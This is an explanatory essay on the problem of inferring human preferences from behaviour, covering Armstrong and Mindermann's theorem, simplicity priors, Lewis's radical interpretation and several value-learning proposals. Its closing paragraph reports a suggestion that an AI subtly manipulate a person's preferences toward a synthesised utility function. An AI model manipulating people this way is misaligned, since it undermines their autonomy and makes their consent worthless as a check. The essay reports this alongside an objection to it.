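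Reversing both signs in any pair, including the human-like one, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the reversed human-like pair, Ben would hate tuna, aim for the tin he hates, and mix up the tins in dim light. A helper who believed this would give him anchovies in both shops.

To measure the harm a wrong description could do, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the difference between the best total reward available and what a policy earns:

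Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

They apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In Ben's case, suppose each reward can be anything from −1 to 1. If tuna is worth −1 and anchovies 1, a machine that always gives him tuna gets 2 less reward per tin than it could have, the largest possible shortfall. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than it could have. That is its worst case, and no other policy has a better one.

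### Why simplicity does not help

The bound assumes that every reward function is possible, including those that seem far-fetched. The usual way to dismiss these is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

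Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces Ben's policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. A few more lines are enough to turn that program into the degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy would do, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. Reversing the human-like pair takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes what Ben wants from its opposite.

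Other measures of simplicity do no better, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, while limiting the complexity of the planner favours the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex might still allow a mixture in which Ben is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

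Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong answer also depends on their conjecture that the human-like pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that a human-like description has to quantify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The description must specify how much of each price was due to bias. They also note that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

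These reasons show that the human-like pair is complicated, but Ben's policy is complicated too. The shortest program for that policy might well compute his choices from his tastes and a tendency to misread labels. If so, the human-like pair is about as short as any, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they add a few lines to the policy. Physics has degenerate theories too, such as one whose only law is a list of everything that ever happens, but few physicists would stop preferring simpler theories because of them.

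Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are within a constant number of bits of the shortest pair, but they don't prove which pair is shortest.

### The choice of language

The order depends on the programming language. A program's shortest length in one language differs from its shortest length in another by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but that amount can be as large as we like. In most of science this matters less as evidence accumulates, because the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. Here all the candidates predict the same behaviour, so for any two of them, h₁ and h₂, the odds never change:

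P(h₁ | C) / P(h₂ | C) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

Whatever ranking of the candidates the language builds in at the start will still be there after a lifetime of observations.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some languages, such as one that abbreviates the human-like pair to "0". Such a language is contrived, since its designer would already have to know what Ben wants. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as reversing a sign or turning a policy into a reward function. They describe the general question of what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

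A less suspicious candidate would have short words for hunger, taste, misreading, forgetting and temptation, and would suit people in general. The lengths below are invented but consistent with the theorem.

| Description of Ben | Ordinary programming language | Language with human psychology built in |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1,000 bits | 410 bits |
| Each degenerate pair | 1,020 bits | 430 bits |
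| Human-like pair | 1,300 bits | 400 bits |
| Human-like pair, both signs reversed | 1,310 bits | 410 bits |

The degenerate pairs also get shorter in the second language, because the shortest way to state Ben's policy is now to state his tastes and his mistakes. The human-like pair is still 30 bits shorter than each of them, which makes it about a billion times more probable. It is also about a thousand times more probable than its own reversal. The second language can still count as reasonable, since turning a policy into a reward function takes about 20 bits in it, and the theorem holds there even though the conjecture fails.

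Choosing this language is at least partly what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational that observation can't supply. The description of the human-like pair became 900 bits shorter because some information about people moved from it into the language. Much of that information is ordinary psychology, such as the fact that people with all sorts of tastes in food misread labels in dim light. An observer could discover this by looking for the language that describes many people's behaviour most briefly.

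An observer could not discover whether people's rewards are positive or negative by looking for short descriptions that fit their behaviour. In a mirror-image language, every reward would have the opposite sign, and the short word for planning would mean aiming for what one least wants. Descriptions in that language would be just as short and would fit everyone's behaviour equally well.

Assuming that people mostly aim for what they want would rule out descriptions with the signs reversed, and few would object to it. It wouldn't rule out the greedy pair, though, and a rule against that particular pair would still allow others that are greedy only on certain days. An adequate assumption has to cover what sorts of things people want and what sorts of mistakes they make.

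One justification for such an assumption is that it is part of what "want" means. Suppose an observer reports that Ben wants tuna in bright shops and anchovies in dim ones. Her reward function fits his behaviour, but neither Ben nor anyone else would call it his preference, so on this view she has described something other than what he wants. This seems right for Ben's choice of fish, but it helps less with Leo's smoking, because people who understand the word "want" still disagree about what he really wants.

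### Shared assumptions, restricted models and other evidence

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions. If so, someone could try to write these assumptions down, or a machine could learn them from what people write.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. When the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997, it would have been ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agrees in *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, but adds that he has tried to lose to his young daughter and failed, because he couldn't get her to see an obvious trick. An observer needs to know both the context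 and what it means, for example that people value US dollars more than Monopoly dollars.

Armstrong tested the language model GPT-3 for such knowledge. He told it that Kasparov had made a weak move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and it answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was instead a young daughter Kasparov was trying to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. These are easy cases, but today's models are far more capable than GPT-3. Armstrong concludes that language models overcome the problem for humans, provided that they use words such as "flourishing" with the same meanings we do and extend them to new situations as we would.

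A model that learns people's assumptions will also learn their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Assumptions that people share can settle what Kasparov wanted, but they can't settle whether violating the independence axiom is a mistake.

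Another reply is that the theorem allows any planner, while more restricted models do give determinate answers. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes a chooser with two cognitive systems active together, one of which has a deliberate ranking. In this model, choices from menus of two and three options are enough to identify the ranking.

A simple model of the same kind shows how this can work. Suppose Ben ranks tuna above anchovies. Half the time he deliberates and takes the fish he ranks highest. Otherwise he follows habit, which favours anchovies over tuna by 3:1. Offered the two, he takes tuna 62.5% of the time. Someone who ranks anchovies higher but habitually takes tuna could do the same, so Ben's choices from this menu don't reveal his ranking. Now add sardines, which Ben ranks last but takes out of habit as often as the other two combined. He takes tuna 56% of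 the time and anchovies 19%, so the odds in favour of tuna rise from 5:3 to 3:1, whereas they would fall for the person who ranks anchovies higher.

The observer gets this answer by assuming that Ben has two systems of this form and that his preference is the deliberate ranking rather than the habit. The observer can use Ben's choices to test the first assumption but not the second.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two possible worlds that would produce the same archive of someone's past behaviour, but in which different actions would be best by that person's standards. Any method that uses only the archive has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the worlds, however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified restrictions could distinguish the two worlds.

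This is good advice for someone with an ordinary archive, but Christiano's table already includes what Ben would say and how he would respond to every experiment. If Ben says "I picked up the wrong tin", the greedy description assigns reward to saying it, as it does to any other action. His remark is evidence about his taste for fish only if the observer assumes that he is usually sincere and knows what he likes. This assumption is modest and probably the most useful one she could make, but it can fail, as it did when people ranked bets one way by pricing them and another way by choosing between them.

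The table leaves out how Ben arrives at his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling after he has bet confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning is different, so someone who could read her reasoning might discover what she wants. To read it, they would first have to know which part of her brain represents Bob's cards.

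Brain measurements could help determine which description of a person's preferences is correct. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) proves that neural data can distinguish two models that no choices could distinguish, if the models imply different distributions of the quantities the brain encodes. But it adds that neither choices nor neural data identify the welfare criterion, the standard for deciding what is good for the person.

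### Radical interpretation

Decades earlier, the philosopher David Lewis (1974)asked a similar question in *Radical Interpretation*, but allowed even more evidence. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, but nothing yet about his mind. He then asked what principles would determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. He proposed six, two of which bear directly on preferences.

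The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires us to represent him as believing and wanting what he ought to, by our own standards. Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who sought a theory on which the person is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In Lewis's own version, Karl's desires should be roughly those that our basic values would produce in someone with his beliefs, but they may also depend on his experience, such as whether he has learned to like raw eel.

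Together, the two principles rule out all the degenerate descriptions of Ben. The indifferent and reversed descriptions violate Rationalization, because the first gives him no reason to take either tin and the others have him acting against his own desires. The greedy description satisfies Rationalization perfectly but violates Charity, because nobody we know wants, for its own sake, to eat tuna from bright shops and anchovies from dim ones. The human-like description does well on both principles if we allow for a misread label when applying Rationalization.

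Neither Rationalization nor Charity would be enough alone. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that, on one reading, any behaviour confirms both. The greedy description shows how this could happen for Rationalization. Charity has a different weakness. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three interpreters with different values would each interpret the same person charitably and reach different results.

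Lewis returned to the problem in 1983 with a proof much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. Suppose Ben has the same evidence and behaves the same way in two possible worlds. In one his friend is loyal, and in the other the friend betrays him and he never finds out. Ben gives the loyal world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the other a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10, so the expected value is 8. If we swap both numbers between the worlds, the expected value is still 8, and the new numbers fit Ben's behaviour equally well. But under the new numbers, Ben is nearly sure that his friend is betraying him, and he prefers betrayal to loyalty.

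Lewis's solution was to presume that people's beliefs and desires concern fairly natural properties. We should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Someone could have the second desire, but we would need positive evidence for it, whereas we can presume the first by default. This comes close to choosing a language in which the first desire is short. Lewis, however, thought that some properties really are more natural than others, so for him the choice would not be up to us.

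The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the opposing view that this distinction only projects human concerns onto the world. That might be harmless for preference inference, since the people under study share those concerns. But naturalness alone can't settle which preferences someone has, because hating tuna is as natural as liking it, and a loyal friend is no more natural than a disloyal one.

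In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) stresses that naturalness was only one of several constraints for Lewis. Lewis also used principles of fit to connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour, and principles of humanity to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. The principles of humanity also limit what people can want for its own sake. Lewis's example of an unintelligible basic desire is a craving for a saucer of mud.

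Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing decision theory fails an interpreter in at least one of three ways: it allows several conflicting interpretations, demands more consistency than real people have, or relies on facts about the mind that the interpreter can't get from physics. Their argument is convincing against an interpreter who uses decision theory alone. But on Elliott's reading, Lewis wanted decision theory only as an approximation to ordinary psychology, which expects people to be more or less rational. Elliott also reads him as relying on the principles of humanity to settle much of what decision theory leaves open.

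But Lewis only sketched these principles. Elliott compares our grasp of them to our grasp of grammar, whose rules we follow without being able to state them. If the comparison is right, language models may have learned much of this ordinary psychology from human text, as they learned grammar. The assumptions would then not be written down anywhere, and we could check them only by testing the models' judgments case by case.

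Lewis did not expect the constraints to leave two perfect but conflicting interpretations of anyone. If somebody proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. But he accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Leo at 45, who smokes most days and wishes he didn't want to, may be another.

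## Defining preferences by what goes on in the mind

In response to his own theorem, Armstrong proposed in a 2019 research agenda to define a person's preferences by their mental judgments of which outcomes are better. Alice may call Bob's bet at poker to take his money or to flatter him, but in each case she imagines a different result and thinks of it as the better one. Armstrong wanted a definition precise enough for a machine to use. The view that preferences are mental is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even economists who tried to rid their subject of psychology in the 1930s still took preferences to be mental evaluations.

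He admits that this is a normative assumption, since physics doesn't require us to count these judgments as preferences. But the assumption avoids the theorem, which is about behaviour alone.

### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong calls a comparison made inside a small mental model a partial preference. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone wondering whether to invite a friend to the cinema. She imagines the film, herself, and the friend being there or not, and almost nothing else matters to the comparison.

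His first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the facts about a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which she isn't. A partial preference consists of two settings of the foreground, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgment that:

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z

For example, someone deciding whether to run or walk home may be thinking about how tired he is, while Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft are in the background. His preference resembles a ceteris paribus preference, except that "every z" covers only the backgrounds he takes for granted, and nobody spells out where that range ends. If Voyager 2 were about to land on him, he would run.

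Armstrong replaced the definition twice within six months. As he explains in *Toy model piece #1*, it can't express "the more people smile, the better", because it compares only two settings. He then allowed any transitive ordering of worlds, complete or not, but this permitted far more structures than he wanted. The version in *Toy model piece #4* uses a function l that turns a world into a slightly worse one:

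x ≻ l(x)

For smiles, l(x) is the same world with one fewer person smiling. Applying l repeatedly produces a chain of worlds from best to worst. Armstrong scales each chain so that its ends differ by 1. If a chain has m worlds and y is n steps below x, then:

U(x) − U(y) = n / (m − 1)

In a room of four people there are five worlds, from no smiles to four, so each smile adds ¼. The equal steps come from the formula, and the person may never have considered whether the fourth smile matters as much as the first. If following l leads back to the starting world, every world along the way gets the same utility. The function l also has to be one-to-one. A reader of *Toy model piece #4* asked how such a function could express "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches", and Armstrong said he would split this into two partial preferences.

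Under Armstrong's test, a variable inside Ben's brain represents tuna if it reliably predicts the presence of tuna. An observer has to avoid contrived variables that match by accident. She must also know whose preference she has found. If Miriam imagines how much Leo would enjoy a cigarette, her brain contains a judgment in favour of cigarettes that isn't her own.

One commenter raised this last problem and predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to extract such models within ten years, but was nonetheless more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values. Armstrong accepted that the neuroscience was mostly science fiction for now. Until it improves, an observer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what people say when they have no reason to lie.

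### One-step hypothetical questions

While Ben reads in an armchair, his brain may contain no active judgment comparing fish. Armstrong therefore includes judgments that Ben would make if something prompted him. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the prompt is a short intervention, such as a friend's question or a television item, that leads a person to form a mental model and judge within it. Ben doesn't have to answer aloud. His preferences at a given time are the judgments he would make in response to each possible prompt if it were the first he received within a short period, such as a week.

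Nobody could ask Ben all these questions, so a machine would have to estimate the results. The questions have to be short because a long argument might give him a preference he didn't have before. They can still be strange, and one of Armstrong's examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a tribe of them today.

Some questions prompt several judgments at once. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes the fire at Notre-Dame, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could save it, but with a 10% risk that all of them would die. Most people would weigh several considerations before deciding whether to send them. Armstrong calls such a preference composite, and he wants the observer to record the simpler judgments behind it.

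A reader asked whether the questions reveal preferences or create them, and Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expected the answers to vary with phrasing and timing, as people's rankings of bets do, but not at random. The observer therefore collects many judgments, some of which contradict one another.

### Combining two conflicting preferences

Suppose Ben thinks about flavour and judges a tuna supper better than an anchovy supper, with a strength, or weight, of 3. When he thinks about overfishing, he judges the anchovy supper better, with a weight of 2. (The numbers are invented.)

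Armstrong's first method turned each partial preference into a utility function over all worlds, then added these functions according to their weights. He rejected this method in *Toy model piece #5* because it can contradict a person's only direct comparison of two options. Suppose Ben judges tuna better than sardines, sardines better than anchovies, and sardines better than herring, all with a weight of 1. If each judgment adds ½ to the better fish and subtracts ½ from the worse, tuna scores ½. Sardines score −½ + ½ + ½, which is also ½, although Ben ranked tuna higher.

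*Full toy model for preference learning* applies a better method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The main results match the utilities that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ w · (U(x) − U(y) − w)²

The sum covers every judgment that some x is better than some y, and w is the judgment's weight. The method is meant to make the utility of x exceed that of y by w, and heavier judgments have more influence. In the four-fish example, it puts tuna one unit above sardines, and sardines one unit above the other two fish.

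For Ben's conflicting judgments, let d be the utility of tuna minus that of anchovies. The sum is 3(d − 3)² + 2(−d − 2)², which is smallest when d = 1. Tuna's utility is therefore one unit higher than that of anchovies, which is the difference between the two weights.

Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are rarely completely opposed, so a compromise usually exists. Suppose the shop also sells tuna caught with a pole and line. Ben finds it as tasty as other tuna and as good for the sea as anchovies. The formula then gives pole-and-line tuna a utility of 3, ordinary tuna 1 and anchovies 0.

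All of this depends on the weights, and nobody knows how to measure the strength of a judgment about flavour on the same scale as one about overfishing. Armstrong suggests looking for mental models in which Ben trades one off against the other. But if Ben has never made that comparison, asking him about it may create weights he didn't have before.

### Preferences about oneself and about preferences

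Armstrong sorts preferences into kinds, because he thinks they should combine in different ways.

| Kind | Example | Role in the synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| About the world | Ben wants fish stocks to recover | Added together according to weight |
| About the person's own identity | Ben wants to be someone who understands black holes | Combined so that none is sacrificed for the others |
| About other preferences | Ben wishes he cared less about flavour | Raises or lowers their weights |
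| About the synthesis | Ben wants uncertain judgments to count for less | Changes the method of combining |
| About the result | Ben doesn't want his synthesised preferences to lead to disaster | Used to check the finished utility function |
| About themselves | Ben wants all simple preferences about preferences to count for less, including this one | Left unsolved |

He treats identity preferences separately because he considers them more fragile. By default, he combines them using a smoothed minimum, so the result depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. If Ben wants to be both honest and brave, a life that scores 5 on each beats one that scores 10 on honesty and 1 on courage, even though its scores add up to less.

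Suppose Ben also wishes he cared more about the sea and less about flavour, and this wish has a weight of 1. In the robot example, a preference about preferences shifts the weights below it by up to its own weight. Ben's weights then become 2 for flavour and 3 for overfishing, so anchovies beat ordinary tuna by one unit, though pole-caught tuna is still best. If the wish had a weight of only 0.25, ordinary tuna would stay ahead of anchovies. This rule avoids assuming that higher-order preferences always override lower ones, but it requires yet another weight that nobody can measure.

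The robot starts with utilities of 10.46 for correctly sorting a red cube and 8.60 for correctly sorting a blue egg. It also has a preference, with a weight of 1, for treating the two alike. After this preference adjusts the weights, the same formula gives 9.84 and 9.22, so the robot values the two almost equally.

The method gives an odd result in the robot example. The robot thinks it is bad for an egg to move along the conveyor belt, but has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs elsewhere. When no preference connects two groups of situations, the method gives both groups the same average utility. It therefore rates an egg at the start of the belt above one on the floor, though the robot never made that judgment.

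The same rule could cause much worse errors. A reader of *Toy model piece #1* imagined someone who thinks more social connection is better when everyone's basic needs are met, and a good safety net is better when she lives in extreme poverty. These judgments concern separate groups of worlds, so the method would rate the comfortable worlds no higher on average than the poor ones. Asking her to compare the two groups would fix this example, but someone has to notice that the comparison is missing.

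Armstrong considers missing judgments the hardest part of the problem. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gives the example of an elected leader who starts to act in an authoritarian way. People may think they should resist tyranny and also put up with elected governments they dislike, without having decided which principle applies to such a leader. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was working on how to extend concepts to situations they weren't made for.

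The synthesis corrects false beliefs but not bad values. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the synthesis keeps his preferences for happiness and respect and drops his preference for the relationship. If he is selfish or bigoted, his utility function will reflect that.

### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also thinks that choices alone are not enough evidence of what people prefer. He cites an experiment in which children pointed to a tray with two treats or one with five, and received the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats even though they understood the rule. An observer who defined preference by choice would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

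Sotala's own definition starts from value in the reinforcement-learning sense, which is expected future reward. He proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain records their value, at least in part, as affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with a concept.

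If affect is a record of value, that would explain how feelings spread. Someone afraid of snakes may start turning down trips to the zoo, then feel anxious about any situation in which a friend might invite him to one. A learning algorithm similarly passes value back from one state to the states that lead to it. Affect also depends on the body's needs, as a record of value should. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but start to like them when short of salt.

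A machine using this definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It could predict how rewarding she would find living with an unfamiliar outcome. If her feelings conflicted, it could simulate how she would reason about the conflict, though the result might depend on which dilemma she considered first.

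Affect doesn't cover everything that drives behaviour, because the brain processes for wanting and liking are distinct. Sotala concentrates on liking because he suspects wanting without liking is closer to compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Concentrating on liking would exclude a craving that Leo gets no pleasure from satisfying, but might also exclude a promise that Miriam wants to keep and feels no warmth about. Sotala says his framework doesn't fully explain inner conflict and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

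### Preferences of physical systems

Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (2016) starts from physics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy the preferences of all beings that have them, so it needs a way to find those beings. Oesterheld uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, as simple model universes. He applies Bayes' rule to a structure s in such a universe:

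P(u | s) ∝ P(s | u) · P(u)

The formula is like the one for inferring Ben's utilities from his choices, but the evidence is now the physical system itself. Two systems that behave alike but have different parts can therefore get different probabilities. The hard part to calculate is P(s | u), the probability of finding such a structure if it has the utility function u. For Ben, someone would have to specify how a being that wanted tuna would probably be built, including how badly it might read labels. This requires the same assumption about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann identified as missing.

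June Ku's *MetaEthical.AI* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including human brains. It looks for the decision algorithm that best describes each brain. The algorithm's steps must correspond to causal processes in the brain, and the algorithm should compress the person's behaviour as much as possible while interpreting the person as being as reasonable as possible. The last requirement is a form of the principle of charity that Lewis used. Ku then works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting from the person's sense data, and uses the algorithm to identify the standards the person applies when deciding what to value.

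The requirement to match the brain rules out many of the degenerate descriptions. If Ben's brain contains a process that compares flavours, the description in which he is indifferent to everything leaves that process out. But Ku's criteria can conflict. A more charitable algorithm may compress Ben's behaviour less well, for example, so someone has to decide how much each criterion counts.

| Definition | What it takes as given | What it computes | What nobody can yet do |
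|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's | A person's mental models and her judgments within them | One utility function, from weighted judgments | Find the judgments in a brain and measure their weights |
| Sotala's | Sources of reward, and the feelings attached to concepts | A map of valued concepts, then a ranking of outcomes | Map a person's concepts and feelings in full |
| Oesterheld's | A physical system, a prior and a likelihood | The probability that the system has each utility function | Specify the likelihood for a human being |
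| Ku's | A complete causal model of the brain and unlimited computing power | The best decision algorithm, then the standards behind the person's values | Obtain the model and carry out the search |

Armstrong's and Sotala's definitions seem more useful at present because an observer can approximate them by asking people questions or measuring their emotional reactions. Oesterheld and Ku state more of the procedure mathematically, but carrying it out would require information and computation that nobody has.

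### Whether to produce a utility function

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are far from a utility function. He still wants to produce one because he thinks it would be more stable. A powerful AI with inconsistent goals might change them in ways nobody could predict, and he expects people to make their own preferences more consistent as they gain more control over their minds. A utility function is also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

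One early reader was impressed by the agenda but unconvinced that utility functions were the right kind of output. Suppose we want a robot that lets people correct it, and we have a test that scores ways of making decisions. We would have to translate the test into a utility function, which scores states of the world, and the translation could introduce mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable. The synthesis will produce a ranking of the hospital and the orchestra for Miriam even though she has none.

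Armstrong's reasons are about what goal to give a machine, and they don't show that Miriam's preferences have this form. An observer who only wants to describe her could keep the list of weighted judgments. Combining them into a single number for each job loses the information that she feels torn between the two.

Armstrong prefers a messy synthesis that keeps as many of Miriam's present preferences as possible, rather than letting her reflect until her preferences are consistent and recording the result. He objects that the latter approach favours simple preferences. Someone who cares about nothing is perfectly consistent, and a person who thinks for a very long time may stop caring about things she values now.

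### Whether there is a fact to get wrong

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, commented that Armstrong's utility function exists in the AI's model of a person, not inside the person. We can describe Ben as a collection of atoms, a set of organs or someone who likes tuna, and only the last description mentions preferences. Steiner concluded that once we choose a model of Ben and a procedure for learning his values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong replied that this was partly why he wrote of synthesising or constructing the utility function instead of learning it.

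Armstrong and Steiner disagree more about the simple judgments from which preferences are built. Armstrong treats Ben's judgment that tuna is tastier as a fact about his brain, so an observer who reports the opposite is wrong. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Steiner suspects that extracting even judgments this simple may require a general way of understanding people. He places human values within a narrow range of levels of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. A machine trained only to predict Ben would tend to model him at a lower level, where it might predict his movements very well without representing anything he wants.

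Steiner also thinks the agenda has too many hand-designed parts, and that large models with plenty of computing power might solve some of the problems better. He is particularly wary of preferences about preferences, because people often endorse general principles that would be disastrous if a machine applied them.

Steiner outlines an alternative in *New year, new research agenda post*. A machine produces a huge variety of models of the world, each with claims about what a person values. It scores them, perhaps on accuracy, simplicity and agreement with labelled examples. It then looks at how the person wants to be modelled, adjusts the scoring rules slightly and repeats. Steiner's example is a smoker whose behaviour fits a desire for cigarettes, but who wants others to model that desire as an addiction rather than a true preference.

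On this view, a description of Leo at 45 can be wrong because it predicts him badly or because it models him in a way he would reject. But the machine learns what he would reject from the same models it is scoring. If its initial rules favour a model in which Leo is happy to smoke, that model will imply that he has no objection to being modelled that way. Steiner lists the choice of initial rules among the problems he hasn't solved.

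The other definitions imply different kinds of error. Under Sotala's definition, a description of Leo's preferences is wrong if his concepts don't carry the feelings it attributes to them. Under Ku's, it is wrong if another decision algorithm satisfies the criteria better, so whether it is right is a matter of fact only once someone has decided how much each criterion counts. Oesterheld's definition gives each description a probability, and two observers with different priors could disagree about Leo even if they knew the position of every atom in his body.

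On Armstrong's view, the observer can be wrong about the judgments and their weights, but the final utility function depends on a rule for combining them, much as an exam grade depends on a rule for combining marks. If the rule has been followed correctly, the result can't be false, though the rule may be a bad one. Armstrong would count a synthesis as a failure if it led to a disaster by the person's own standards. For example, a machine might end all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. Nearly everyone would judge the resulting loneliness to be worse, so a synthesis that included those judgments should avoid it.

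We could check the result by showing it to Ben and asking whether it is right. Armstrong thinks Ben will probably say no, because people tend to reject values that someone else imposes on them, whatever those values are. He suggests involving Ben in constructing the utility function. He also suggests that, if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate Ben's preferences towards it. A reader asked why Ben shouldn't be free to change the function instead. Manipulation would also make Ben's agreement worthless as evidence that the function is right.
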